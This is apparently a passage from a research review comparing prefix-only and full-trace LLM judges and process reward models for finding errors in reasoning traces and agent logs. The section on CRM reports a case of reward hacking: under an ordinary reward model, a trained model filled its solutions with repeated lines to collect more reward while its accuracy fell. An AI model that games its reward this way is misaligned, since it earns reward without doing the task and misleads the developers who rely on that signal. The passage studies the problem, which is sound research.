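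Two step scores in Zhang and colleagues' results fell slightly when the judge had the true answer, although they write that it improved every score. The answer had its largest effect on step accuracy in step-by-step judging of short logs, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 25.5%. Step-by-step judging led all-at-once judging on those logs by 13 points with the answer and by under 2 without it. The step-by-step judge therefore got its best result while knowing what the agents should have concluded, which a strict prefix-only judge would not know.

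All-at-once judging was better at finding roughly where the error was in a long log. It came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step judging. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two, using all-at-once judging to pick an agent and then checking only that agent's steps one by one. The combined method found the exact step in 12.3% of long logs, up from 7.9% for step-by-step judging alone. It used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for all-at-once judging.

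Step-by-step judging may have blamed the wrong agent so often because the judge stops at the first step it flags as a mistake. If that step was correct, or the mistake did no harm, the judge still blames the agent that took the step and doesn't check later ones.

### Newer judges and disputed labels

The labels themselves are open to dispute. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they considered responsible in 289 failed runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and just one expert marked 56.1% of them. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct can therefore penalise a judge for an answer that a qualified person would accept. LLM judges in the study ranked the responsible steps much better than chance, but the study tested only all-at-once judging.

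Newer models score higher even on the original labels. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of short logs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of long ones. It isn't clear which kind of judging produced these scores. The paper labels them "direct prompting", but the small models' scores under that label match their step-by-step scores elsewhere in the paper.

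The direct comparison, with seven small models, contradicts the original finding. On short logs, six of the seven identified the right step more often when they read everything at once. The average was 17.7%, compared with 13.4% for step-by-step judging. On long logs, three did better step by step, one did worse and three tied, but a single log changes accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. All-at-once judging also no longer had a clear advantage in identifying the agent. Do and colleagues had found that small judges gained the most from seeing only the prefix, but that benefit may not extend to agent logs or to judges that stop at their first flag.

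Zheng and colleagues got much better results from the same small models by training a simple classifier on their internal states. It scored the state at the end of each step and chose the highest-scoring step, which was the correct one in 37–48% of short logs and 18–29% of long ones. Because these models read from left to right, each score depends only on the log up to that point. The classifier still avoids accumulating false alarms, because it compares all the scores before choosing. Choosing the highest score works only because every log is known to contain a decisive error. The classifier was also trained on labelled logs, while the prompted judges were not.

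Another benchmark may provide stronger contrary evidence. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ways of using GPT-4.1 to find the earliest error on Agent Error Bench. AgentDebug found it in 45.0% of cases, direct prompting in 28.0%, binary search in 18.7% and "brute force" in 12.0%. The last three resemble the three methods in Who&When, so brute force may mean checking each step in turn, though the name alone doesn't establish that. If so, step-by-step judging found the earliest error less than half as often as reading everything.

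### Why might judging one step at a time help?

When step-by-step judging finds more errors, there are at least three possible reasons. The judge can't be biased by later steps, it reads less text, and it only has to assess one step instead of searching the whole solution for an error.

These results give little direct support for hindsight bias. If a good ending made judges lenient, they should have missed many of the errors planted in Mittal and Arike's solutions, because the steps after each error still led to the original conclusion. Yet full-trace judges reported an error in 88–94% of these solutions, and their main fault was reporting errors in too many solutions that had none. In Who&When, every run failed, so no good ending could have hidden an early mistake. Later text might still have drawn the all-at-once judge towards late steps, as it may have done in He and colleagues' experiment.

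Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation for Who&When, arguing that language models struggle to find a specific detail in a long text. If so, step-by-step judging should help most with long traces. GPT-4 partly fits this pattern on BIG-Bench Mistake, where it gained 27 points on the 24-step bracket traces and lost one point on five-step arithmetic. But GPT-4 also gained 27 points on logic puzzles with only eight steps. On Who&When, step-by-step accuracy fell especially sharply as the logs grew longer. Two of Mittal and Arike's three judges caught more planted errors near the end of a solution, where the prefix was longest, perhaps because they had more earlier work to check the step against.

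There is better evidence for asking the judge a narrower question than for hiding later steps from it. Park and colleagues more than doubled the detection of omissions by changing the prompt alone, and Zhang and colleagues improved step-by-step judging by restricting it to one agent's steps. A developer could get this benefit by showing the judge the whole trace and asking about one step at a time. False alarms could still build up, because the judge would still give a verdict on each step.

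## When does a judge need to see what comes later?

A prefix-only judge can check whether a step follows from what came before it, but it can't see how the model later uses that step. This matters most on hard problems, where models try things out, change course and prepare results for later use. Two process reward models, GPRM and BiPRM, find errors better when they can use later steps. Seeing those steps probably explains some of the improvement, but both experiments also changed things other than what the judge could see.

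### A trial value

A farm has 10 animals, all of them chickens or rabbits, with 28 legs in total. Asked how many are rabbits, a model writes three steps:

1. Suppose there are 5 rabbits.
2. Then there are 5 chickens and 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30 legs, which is 2 too many.
3. Replacing a rabbit with a chicken removes 2 legs, so there are 4 rabbits.

The answer is right. A judge that sees only the question and step 1 has some reason to fail the step for relevance, because the question doesn't mention 5 rabbits. If the judge reads the whole trace, it will pass the step, because step 3 uses the 2 extra legs from the trial to get the answer.

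A more capable prefix-only judge might recognise the step as a trial and pass it. But another model could write the same first step and then drop it:

1. Suppose there are 5 rabbits.
2. It is easier to call the number of rabbits *r*, so 4*r* + 2(10 − *r*) = 28.
3. This gives 2*r* = 8, so *r* = 4.

Here the trial contributes nothing. The judge's input for step 1 is identical in the two traces, so a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input must be wrong about one of them. If a share *p* of such trials turn out to be useful, no prefix-only judge can expect to be right about more than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, because the prefix doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the useful trials from the others.

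Lemmas raise the same problem. A judge can verify at once that a square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, but may not see the purpose of this step until the model adds two squares ten steps later.

Proofs by contradiction are different, because later text can show what a step means. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, a model might write "√2 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* share no factor". This is false as a claim but correct as an assumption that the proof goes on to refute. If the model writes "suppose", a prefix-only judge can tell that the line is an assumption. Without that word, the contradiction may be the first sign that it was one. In that case, later text can justify changing the verdict on the step's correctness as well as its relevance.

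### Mistakes that the model corrects

Corrected mistakes are a weaker reason to show the judge later steps. *Beyond the First Error* includes a trace that compares the speeds of five runners. In step 5, the model divides Briana's distance of 4 by a time of 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. In step 8, it checks its work but divides 2.5 by 4 by mistake and gets 0.625 again. In step 9, it corrects the speed to 1.6, and it then reaches the right final answer.

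A prefix-only judge can reject step 5 by doing the division. It can also recognise step 9 as a correction, since the mistake is in that step's prefix. Seeing the later steps could mislead a judge at step 5, because step 8 appears to confirm the wrong number. Those steps matter only for grading the whole solution, since a rule that every step must pass would fail a solution that the model had repaired.

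Existing process reward models are less accurate on solutions that contain a mistake and its correction. *Beyond the First Error* tested three of them on solutions that all reached the right answer. Their accuracy was 98%, 93% and 79% on solutions without errors, and fell to 88%, 59% and 27% on solutions with a corrected mistake.

Changing the training labels may fix much of this without showing the model later steps. The same paper reports a new model that scores each step from its prefix, trained on labels that count a successful correction as right. Its F1 score on individual steps was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best of five other models. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The test labels followed the same rules as the training labels, which favoured the new model. The language model that wrote the training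 labels was also given the whole solution and the reference answer, so hindsight bias could have entered the training data.

Models reconsider their work more often on harder problems. *Beyond the First Error* found an average of 2.5 words such as "rethink" or "reconsider" per solution on grade-school problems and 12 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. But these words often don't lead to a correction. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models' reflections after a first candidate answer mostly confirm it. According to *FoE* (2026), when a model writes further solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct become more common than real corrections. A judge that trusts a model's later account of its work would therefore often be too lenient.

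### GPRM's case for seeing everything

Unlike Causal Stepwise Evaluation, GPRM, a process reward model built by Zhang and colleagues, uses every later step to judge the current one. Its input also includes the question and the earlier steps, with its own verdicts on them. It writes an analysis that ends in a verdict and covers whether the step agrees with the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the original problem and whether it is valid in itself.

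Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge without later steps can mistake a useful detour for the first error. They tested this by removing parts of the input from a version with 4 billion parameters:

| What GPRM sees besides the question, the earlier steps and the current step | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 57.0 |
| Its earlier verdicts | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| Later steps | 69.8 | 61.1 |
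| Both | 72.9 | 72.3 |

Removing only the later steps lowered the score from 72.3 to 56.3 on ProcessBench, but from 72.9 to just 71.6 on PRMBench.

The gain on ProcessBench depends heavily on the earlier verdicts. Without them, later steps raised the score by only 4.1 points, from 57.0 to 61.1. This setup matches Do and colleagues' comparison more closely, since the judges there never see their own earlier verdicts.

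Later steps also helped GPRM locate errors. Without them, it correctly identified the first wrong step in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it named the wrong step in only 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the model no longer penalising detours. But *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports that ProcessBench solutions average only about seven steps, so they have less room for detours than the long traces of current reasoning models.

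Seeing the later steps may also have made GPRM more lenient. With full input, it identified the exact step with the error in about 66% of ProcessBench's flawed solutions, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. If the percentages for misplaced and missed errors describe the same solutions, GPRM missed about 18% of errors when it could see later steps, up from 13.2% when it couldn't. Its improvement would then have come mainly from raising fewer false alarms, while it missed a few more errors.

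### Why the two benchmarks disagree

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 mathematics solutions, 400 of them to grade-school problems and the rest to harder ones, and people marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly that step and the share of sound solutions that it approves in full, so it stays low if either share is low.

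PRMBench compares the judge's verdicts with the labels step by step, including steps after the first error. It covers simplicity (for instance, whether a solution avoids redundant steps), soundness and sensitivity to details.

A small change in a judge's false alarm rate affects ProcessBench scores much more than PRMBench scores, because false alarms add up over the steps before an error. If six sound steps precede the first error, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate per step reaches the error without a false alarm 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At a 10% rate, this falls to 53% (0.90⁶). If seeing later steps mostly helps a judge avoid occasional false alarms, it could have a large effect on ProcessBench scores and a small one on PRMBench scores.

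The steps after an error may also contribute to the difference. Knowing which earlier steps were wrong helps in judging these later ones, and GPRM's own verdicts provide that information. Removing those verdicts lowered the PRMBench score by 3.1 points, more than removing the later steps did.

### Did GPRM need the later steps, or had it learned to expect them?

In their analysis of running costs, Zhang and colleagues say they compared the "identical" model with and without later steps, after the same training. They therefore seem to have removed the later steps from GPRM's input without retraining it. GPRM had learned from examples that included later steps, and the analysis it produces has to discuss how those steps use the current one. Some of the 16-point drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

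Other results suggest that GPRM is sensitive to such changes. Dropping the part of its analysis about the original problem lowered its ProcessBench score by 7.6 points, and dropping the check of the step's own validity lowered it by 9.4. Neither change should have removed any of the solution's text.

The cost analysis also appears to overstate the gain from later steps, which it puts at about 11 points. For the model without later steps, it uses an average score of 61.6 on the two benchmarks. That is the average of 66.2 and 57.0, the scores with both later steps and earlier verdicts removed. Removing only the later steps gives an average of 64.0, so some of the gain seems to come from the verdicts.

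A fairer test would train a second model on prefixes alone. The closest available comparison is with GenPRM, which isn't given later steps and scored 74.3 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' own results. GPRM scored 72.3 in the version used for these tests and 74.3 after further training. This comparison isn't controlled either, because GenPRM has 7 billion parameters to GPRM's 4 billion and was trained differently. But it shows that a model can do well on ProcessBench without later steps, and that 56.3 is a poor estimate of what prefix-only judging can achieve.

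GPRM could also have learned a shortcut from its training data. For the second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues took solutions that stopped at the first error, had another model continue each one, and kept only the continuations that ended in a wrong answer. GPRM could therefore learn to reject a step because the final answer is wrong, without finding anything wrong with the step itself. It might also learn to detect the change in writing style where the other model took over, right after the error.

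That shortcut fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, about half of the solutions with right answers are flawed, so scoring GPRM separately on those flawed solutions would show how much it relies on the ending.

The second stage can't have caused the 16-point drop, because Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the model from before that stage. But the first stage had a similar weakness. Another model inserted an error into a sound solution and carried its effects into the later steps, so those steps could also reveal that something had gone wrong.

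### Reading the solution backwards

BiPRM comes from a different team. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues added a second reading to an ordinary process reward model. The forward reading scores a step from the question and the earlier steps. The backward reading takes the steps in reverse order, so it scores a step from the question and the later steps, without seeing the earlier ones. A small extra network then sets a weight *w* for each step:

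score = *w* × forward score + (1 − *w*) × backward score

On ProcessBench, the average F1 score rose from 24.6 with the forward reading alone to 30.2 with both readings. These averages cover the benchmark's four parts and three training methods, all with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. BiPRM scored higher in all 12 cases, but one case, a rise from 13.3 to 32.9, accounted for more than a quarter of the total gain. Both averages are far below GPRM's 72.3.

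This compares two readings with one, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on another task, picking the best of several candidate solutions. Averaged over 12 settings, the chosen solution was right 46.9% of the time with one forward reader, 47.7% with two and 50.9% with BiPRM. A second forward reader gave less than a quarter of BiPRM's improvement. They didn't repeat this check on ProcessBench, where the task is to find errors.

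The backward reading was also more accurate than the forward one on early steps, roughly the first 10% to 30% of a solution, while the forward reading was better near the end. BiPRM learned to give each reading more weight where it was more accurate. This is what we would expect if early steps are hard to judge from their prefix.

But the labels in this test were rollout labels, which record whether continuations from a step reach the right answer. The rest of the solution is one such continuation, so seeing it may help a model predict the label without showing whether the step was justified. The finding is therefore better evidence about how promising early steps are than about whether they are justified.

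In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Step 1 correctly lists the next terms as 3, 7 and 15. Step 2 guesses that the general formula is 2*n* − 1. This step scored 1.00 in the forward reading and 0.29 in the backward reading. Zhang and colleagues say that the forward reading accepted the formula as a plausible guess yet to be checked. But the formula gives 5 for the third term, which step 1 had already found to be 7, so the judge could have caught the error without seeing any later steps.

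Another example shows the risk of reading backwards. A circle's area divided by its circumference is 20, so π*r*² / (2π*r*) = 20. The solution simplifies this to *r*² / *r* = 20, losing the 2, and concludes that the radius is 20 instead of 40. The faulty simplification scored 0.01 when read forward but 0.63 when read backward. Zhang and colleagues explain that the later steps follow smoothly from the mistake. This is the leniency that Do and colleagues warn about, and BiPRM avoided most of it only because the forward score brought the combined score down to 0.18.

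The idea of judging steps after reading the whole chain predates both systems. In *CausalGPT* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), some language models answered questions and others evaluated their reasoning. The evaluators read the full chain before judging each part, which Tang and colleagues called "non-causal" evaluation. They argued that this can reveal mistakes a model misses while solving one sub-question at a time.

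Removing this check lowered accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 73.5% to 70.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo and from 78.0% to 76.2% with Claude. That supports having a check, but it doesn't show that the evaluator needs to read ahead, because Tang and colleagues didn't test an evaluator that saw only the preceding context.

### What a prefix-only judge could do instead

One reply is that the judge can assess whether 5 rabbits was a sensible value to try, given only the context before that step. It was, since 5 is half of 10 and the leg count is easy to check. This doesn't measure whether the trial helped, but it does grade the choice fairly.

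The evidence for this is indirect. On Do and colleagues' grade-school benchmark, the four stronger judges marked fewer steps as irrelevant when they saw only the prefix, which suggests that they don't automatically reject steps whose purpose isn't yet clear. But grade-school problems need few trial steps, and Do and colleagues didn't report results for those steps separately. The evidence for corrected mistakes is more direct, since *Beyond the First Error* improved a prefix-only model by changing its labelling rules.

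The judge could also answer "undetermined". It would pass "Suppose there are 5 rabbits" on coherence and leave its relevance open until a later step used the result or the trace ended. The judge wouldn't have to guess, but it could overuse the option on difficult steps, so a developer would have to track how often it did. None of the experiments described so far tests this option.

A developer could also remove whatever the model has retracted and have the judge grade the remaining derivation, though none of these experiments tests that either. This would work for Briana's speed, where the corrected value replaces the wrong one, but less well for the rabbits, because the final step relies on the leg count from the rejected trial. Someone also has to read the later steps to know what the model retracted, so the method isn't strictly prefix-only.

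Another option is to judge in two passes. The judge first records a verdict based on the prefix. It then reads the rest of the trace and records a second verdict without deleting the first. The table shows how this might work for the rabbit problem and for the pen problem, where the model wrote 98 for 12 × 8:

| Step | First verdict | Second verdict | Should the change stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose there are 5 rabbits" | Relevance undetermined | Relevant, because step 3 uses the 2 extra legs | Yes, the later step shows that the trial helped |
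| "12 × 8 = 98" | Incorrect | Correct, because the final answer is right | No, the answer doesn't change the product |

A developer could let the judge cite later steps as grounds for changing a verdict on relevance. To change a verdict on coherence or correctness, the judge would have to point to something it had overlooked or misread in the step or its prefix, such as an unmarked assumption, even if later text drew its attention to the problem. Factual claims that the judge can't check from the prefix would need an exception, because a later calculation may be the best evidence available.

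Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Liu and colleagues collected verdicts on the same actions with and without the later steps, but didn't ask the judge to revise its first verdict. BiPRM produces separate forward and backward scores and does better when it combines them. But its backward reading doesn't include the earlier steps or the forward score, so it can't review the first verdict either. Neither study shows whether a revised verdict would agree with experts more often than a verdict from a single reading of the full trace.

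The designer of a two-pass test would also have to decide whether the judge sees its first verdict during the second pass. If it does, it may defend that verdict instead of reconsidering it. If it doesn't, it can't explain what it overlooked, and the designer would have to compare the two verdicts separately to find out.

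## Does prefix-only judging improve training and feedback?

Models trained on solutions that a prefix-only judge had approved did slightly better on competition mathematics, but the experiment was small and didn't test whether hiding the later steps helped. The case for prefix-only judging is stronger when checking a model while it writes, because there are no later steps for the judge to see unless another model generates them. Reward models are harder to classify because they can score a step from its prefix alone after being trained on labels that depend on how solutions ended.

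### Choosing solutions to train on

Do and colleagues used Causal Stepwise Evaluation to pick training data for models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 of 159,000 solutions written by Gemini, choosing only solutions in which every step was judged relevant and coherent. They compared this set with s1K, 1,000 examples that other researchers had picked from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. The table gives each trained model's accuracy and the percentage of its solutions in which every step was coherent or relevant.

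| Model | Training set | Accuracy | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | s1K | 16.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| 4B | Prefix-only selection | 18.9 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 8B | s1K | 18.9 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| 8B | Prefix-only selection | 24.4 | 41.1 | 45.6 |
| 32B | s1K | 30.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 32B | Prefix-only selection | 36.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |

Do and colleagues don't name the test behind these figures, but AIME24 is the only one of the experiment's three tests that fits them. It has 30 problems, and every score is a multiple of 1/90, as it would be if each model tried each problem three times. If the test is AIME24, the accuracy gains are 2 problems out of 30 for the 32B model, 1.7 for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 4B model. Across the three models, the new selection produced 72 right answers in 270 attempts, compared with 59 for s1K. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the difference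 in accuracy would run from about −2 to +12 percentage points.

The selection also beat s1K on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and beat a random selection, so the improvement may well be real. But no model was trained on solutions picked by a full-trace judge, so the results don't show that hiding the later steps caused the gain. The two sets also contain different problems, and requiring every step to pass may favour short solutions or easy problems. A fair test would add a third set of 1,000 solutions, picked by the same judge using the same criteria but with the whole trace visible.

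The gains in coherence and relevance are weaker evidence than the gains in accuracy, because Do and colleagues measured them with the same method they used to select the training data. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style of writing, a model trained on the judge's selections will learn that style and score better without reasoning better.

Do and colleagues also tried deleting individual low-quality steps from an existing training set, which helped less than selecting whole solutions. Deletion risks removing steps that later ones depend on. In the rabbit problem, a prefix-only judge might reject "Suppose there are 5 rabbits", and deleting that step would leave the 2 extra legs in the final step unexplained.

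In a simpler intervention without a judge, Do and colleagues prompted two models to keep every step relevant and coherent. This raised accuracy on AIME24 and AIME25 by an average of 1.1 points, or about a third of a problem per exam.

### What rollout labels measure

Suppose a developer wants a rollout label for the first step of the pen trace, which gives 12 × 8 as 98. A model continues from that step eight times. In five continuations it recovers from the mistake and reaches $162, and in three it keeps using 98 and ends at $166. The label is 5/8, or 0.625.

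This is called a soft label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The hard label for this step is 1, so the step counts as correct even though its product is wrong.

Hard labels can be very generous. If each continuation succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that *N* continuations produce a hard label of 1 is

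1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ,

as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out. With *r* = 0.1 and eight continuations, this comes to 57%. A step from which the model fails nine times out of ten would still count as correct more often than not.

Soft labels avoid this problem but are noisy. If the true chance of success from a step is 62.5%, the number of successes in eight new continuations will differ from five 72% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the count itself, five successes in eight trials, instead of treating 0.625 as the exact target.

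More continuations reduce the noise, but *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label still depends on the ability of the model that wrote them. A strong model might recover from the 98 every time, while a weak one might fail even after a correct step.

Training a prefix-only reward model on rollout labels does use information from after the prefix, but not in the way that worries critics of full-trace judging. A rollout label averages over many possible endings, so it estimates the chance of success from that prefix without giving special weight to the original trace's ending.

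Labels from a full-trace judge are more of a concern. If the judge doesn't penalize arithmetic slips when the final answer is right, a reward model trained on its labels will learn not to penalize the kinds of slip that models usually recover from, even though it scores steps without access to the final answer.

### Rewarding steps for later success

Two recent reward models include later success in their scores on purpose. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built BiRM, which gives each partial solution two scores. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct, and the other estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there. The total is

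correctness + β × chance of success,

where β sets the balance. The idea comes from A\*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining. Despite the similar name, BiRM doesn't read solutions backwards as BiPRM does.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which combines the two ideas in one probability. A solution enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer lead to the right answer. CRM estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that step *t* enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability of still being on course after step *t* is then

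*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × ... × (1 − *h*(*t*)),

and the reward for each step is log(1 − *h*(*t*)). If three steps have *h* values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, *S* falls to 0.9, then 0.72, then 0.36. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to the logarithm of 0.36. Each step therefore gets a definite share of the estimated chance of success.

Both models see only the prefix and the current step when they score, but their labels have different sources:

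| Score | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| BiRM, correctness | An LLM judge that saw the whole solution and the reference answer |
| BiRM, chance of success | Eight continuations from each step |
| CRM | Whether the final answer is right and, if not, where the solution first entered a wrong state |

BiRM's correctness score is thus open to hindsight bias, since it learned from a full-trace judge.

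By CRM's definition, the pen trace never entered a wrong state, because it reaches the right answer, 162 dollars. Training on it would therefore raise the score for the false step "12 × 8 = 98". CRM treats every flawed solution with a right answer this way, though these solutions most need step-by-step grading.

Combining correctness with later success seems to help in finding right answers. Chen and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 128 to 512 candidate solutions and averaged the results over three test sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary PRM picked a right solution 51.5% of the time, a PRM trained on rollout labels 51.3%, and BiRM, which combines the two signals, 54.1%. With two Qwen models, BiRM beat the ordinary PRM by 1.1 and 2.0 points. The researchers chose a separate β between 1.0 and 3.5 for each model and test set, which may have inflated BiRM's scores.

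CRM's clearest advantage came in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns to produce whatever earns the most reward. With an ordinary PRM, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had started to fill its solutions with repeated lines. This is called reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task better. The model trained with CRM avoided this and solved 77.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for rewards based only on checking the final answer. On AIME24, the figures were 43.3%, 10.0% and 30.0%. Adding answer checking to CRM lowered its AIME24 score to 33.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems, so small differences on that test mean little.

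The ordinary PRM also scored each step from its prefix, so prefix-only scoring doesn't prevent reward hacking. The repetition probably arose partly because a PRM gives every step a score above zero, so each extra line adds to the total, while CRM's rewards are never above zero. But positive rewards can't be the whole explanation, because taking the logarithm of the PRM's scores also removes them, and training still failed, with solutions becoming very short.

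CRM also needed labels for where solutions first went wrong, not just the final outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues removed those labels, its accuracy in picking the best of 128 solutions to MATH500 problems fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. With a tenth of the labels, accuracy was 47.6%.

Later success is the right target when a developer needs only the answer and uses the score to choose which partial solution to continue. For example, a search that abandoned the pen trace at the 98 would lose a solution that ends at the right price. But later success is the wrong target when someone will rely on the reasoning steps, as in a proof or an audit, or when the aim is to teach a model to reason soundly.

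A partial remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success instead of its level. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which add a term for how much a step improves on the one before. If the chance of solving the pen problem is 0.9 before the first step and 0.625 after it, the rollout label is still fairly high, but the change of −0.275 shows that the step did harm. This method would still miss a wrong step from which the model always recovers, because the chance of success wouldn't change.

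### Judging a step before the next one exists

When a model is still writing, a judge can work from the prefix or pay for a continuation. GPRM, the reward model that uses later steps, shows what the second choice costs. In a guided search, the solving model proposes eight versions of the next step, the judge picks one, and the process repeats. GPRM can't score a proposed step until a model has extended it into a full solution. Zhang and colleagues compared the costs with and without later steps in three settings:

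| Use | Extra tokens | Score without later steps | Score with later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in a finished solution | 9.6% | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Picking the best of eight finished solutions | 15.9% | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Guided search while the model writes | 71.7% | 48.6 | 55.0 |

The first row averages two error-finding benchmarks, and the other rows give the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six sets. When a solution is finished, the later steps already exist, so the judge only has to read them. In the live search, using later steps raised the percentage solved by 6.4 points, but it also raised the token count from about 152,000 to 262,000 per problem and the time from 17.7 to 25.2 seconds.

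The gain may be overestimated, because GPRM was trained with later steps in view. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the methods using the same number of tokens. A prefix-only judge with 71.7% more tokens could evaluate more candidates at each step, which might close some of the gap.

A generated continuation also shows only one way the solution could go. It resembles a rollout label based on a single trial, except that the judge reads the text instead of just checking the answer. The solving model may go wrong after a sound step or recover after a bad one, and the judge could then blame the sound step or excuse the bad one because of what happened to follow. Generating continuations therefore adds a risk of hindsight bias where there was none.

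Predicting success from the prefix also has problems. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes CER, which scores a coding agent's unfinished run against a rubric. CER is designed to compare runs at the same step. To test whether it could also reward individual steps, the researchers followed one run on each of 500 software problems. At step 10 the average score was 0.431, and by step 100 it had reached 0.852, although the share of runs that would succeed stayed the same.

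The scores became much less accurate as probability estimates as the runs went on. Their cross-entropy, a measure of error, rose from 0.755 to 3.514, whereas always guessing 50% would give 0.693. An agent rewarded for each increase in the score could get more reward just by taking more steps. The paper concludes that CER can rank candidates at a fixed length but can't serve as a general process reward model.

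### Correcting a step before the model continues

A judge that catches a mistake early can also prompt a correction. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested this on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. To answer "In which country was the director of this film born?", a model has to find the director and then the birthplace. In SAFE, the model writes one such link at a time, as two entities and the relation between them. A separate verifier receives the question, the passages and the steps so far. If the passages don't support the newest step, the verifier explains what is wrong and suggests a fix, and the model tries again before continuing.

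Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no verification and 85.6% with SAFE, which they report as a gain of 8.8 points. The average gain over the better of two baselines for each model was 7.3 points. The largest improvement was 11.7 points on MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest reasoning chains.

The other baseline had each model check its own steps as it went, which lowered average accuracy to 75.2%. These checks were also prefix-only, so judging from the prefix alone isn't enough to make feedback useful. SAFE's verifier, by contrast, was a separate model trained for the task on 11,500 examples.

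Some of SAFE's benefit probably comes from help with the answer rather than from detecting errors. Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% with either the full feedback or the verifier's suggestions alone, but only 77.9% with just the explanation of what was wrong. All five models also started between 67% and 81% and ended between 84% and 86%. One would expect this if the verifier, which had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, were supplying much of the missing knowledge. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about 3 points each on 300 questions.

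The verifier can also report that the passages don't contain the fact a step needs. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each of 300 questions and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected the gap. Fetching passages with these queries raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. A judge that waited for the final answer could still find the gap, but only after the model had guessed the missing fact.

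SAFE wasn't compared with a verifier that reads the finished answer and then sends the model back to the first bad step. Its results therefore support early correction by a trained verifier, but they don't show that seeing later steps would have made the verifier's judgments worse. Early correction also fails if the model ignores it, and Kwon and colleagues found cases where this happened even though the correction was accurate.

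### Flagging too late or too early

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyze verifiers that learn while they check a model's reasoning. If the first faulty step in a trace is step 4, they call it a soundness mistake to flag a later step, such as step 6, or to find no fault. Flagging an earlier step, such as step 2, is a completeness mistake.

They prove that finding the first error in a complete trace is equivalent to checking one prefix at a time, in the sense that a learner can achieve the same limits on both kinds of mistake. The proof assumes that the question and the earlier steps are enough to determine whether a step is correct. This is disputed for trial values and unmarked assumptions, so the proof doesn't settle the argument in favour of prefix-only judging.

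In theory, a verifier that must never flag an error too late can make far more mistakes overall. Suppose the right checking rule is one of 1,024 candidates, and the verifier has to learn which from feedback. If it may both reject sound steps and flag errors too late, it can always find the rule with at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake can rule out half of the remaining candidates. If it must never flag too late, it may make 1,023 mistakes in the worst case, because it has to reject a sound step whenever even one remaining candidate would reject it. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single late flag reduces the total to one mistake.

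Late flags do more damage in live use. If the verifier accepts a faulty step, everything after it builds on the error, but if it rejects a sound step, the model can usually just try again. For example, a model that gets each next step of a 13-step problem right half the time completes a sound solution about once in 8,000 attempts without help. Suppose a verifier checks each step, rejecting 10% of sound steps and accepting 8% of faulty ones, close to o4-mini's rates in Mittal and Arike's tests. If the model retries each step until one passes and the verdicts are independent, 33% of the solutions will be sound. Halving the false alarms raises this only to 35%, but halving the missed errors raises it to 57%.

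False alarms are the main weakness of step-by-step judging on finished solutions, but in live checking they mostly waste time. A strict prefix-only judge may therefore be useful for guiding a model as it writes a solution, even if it grades finished solutions poorly.

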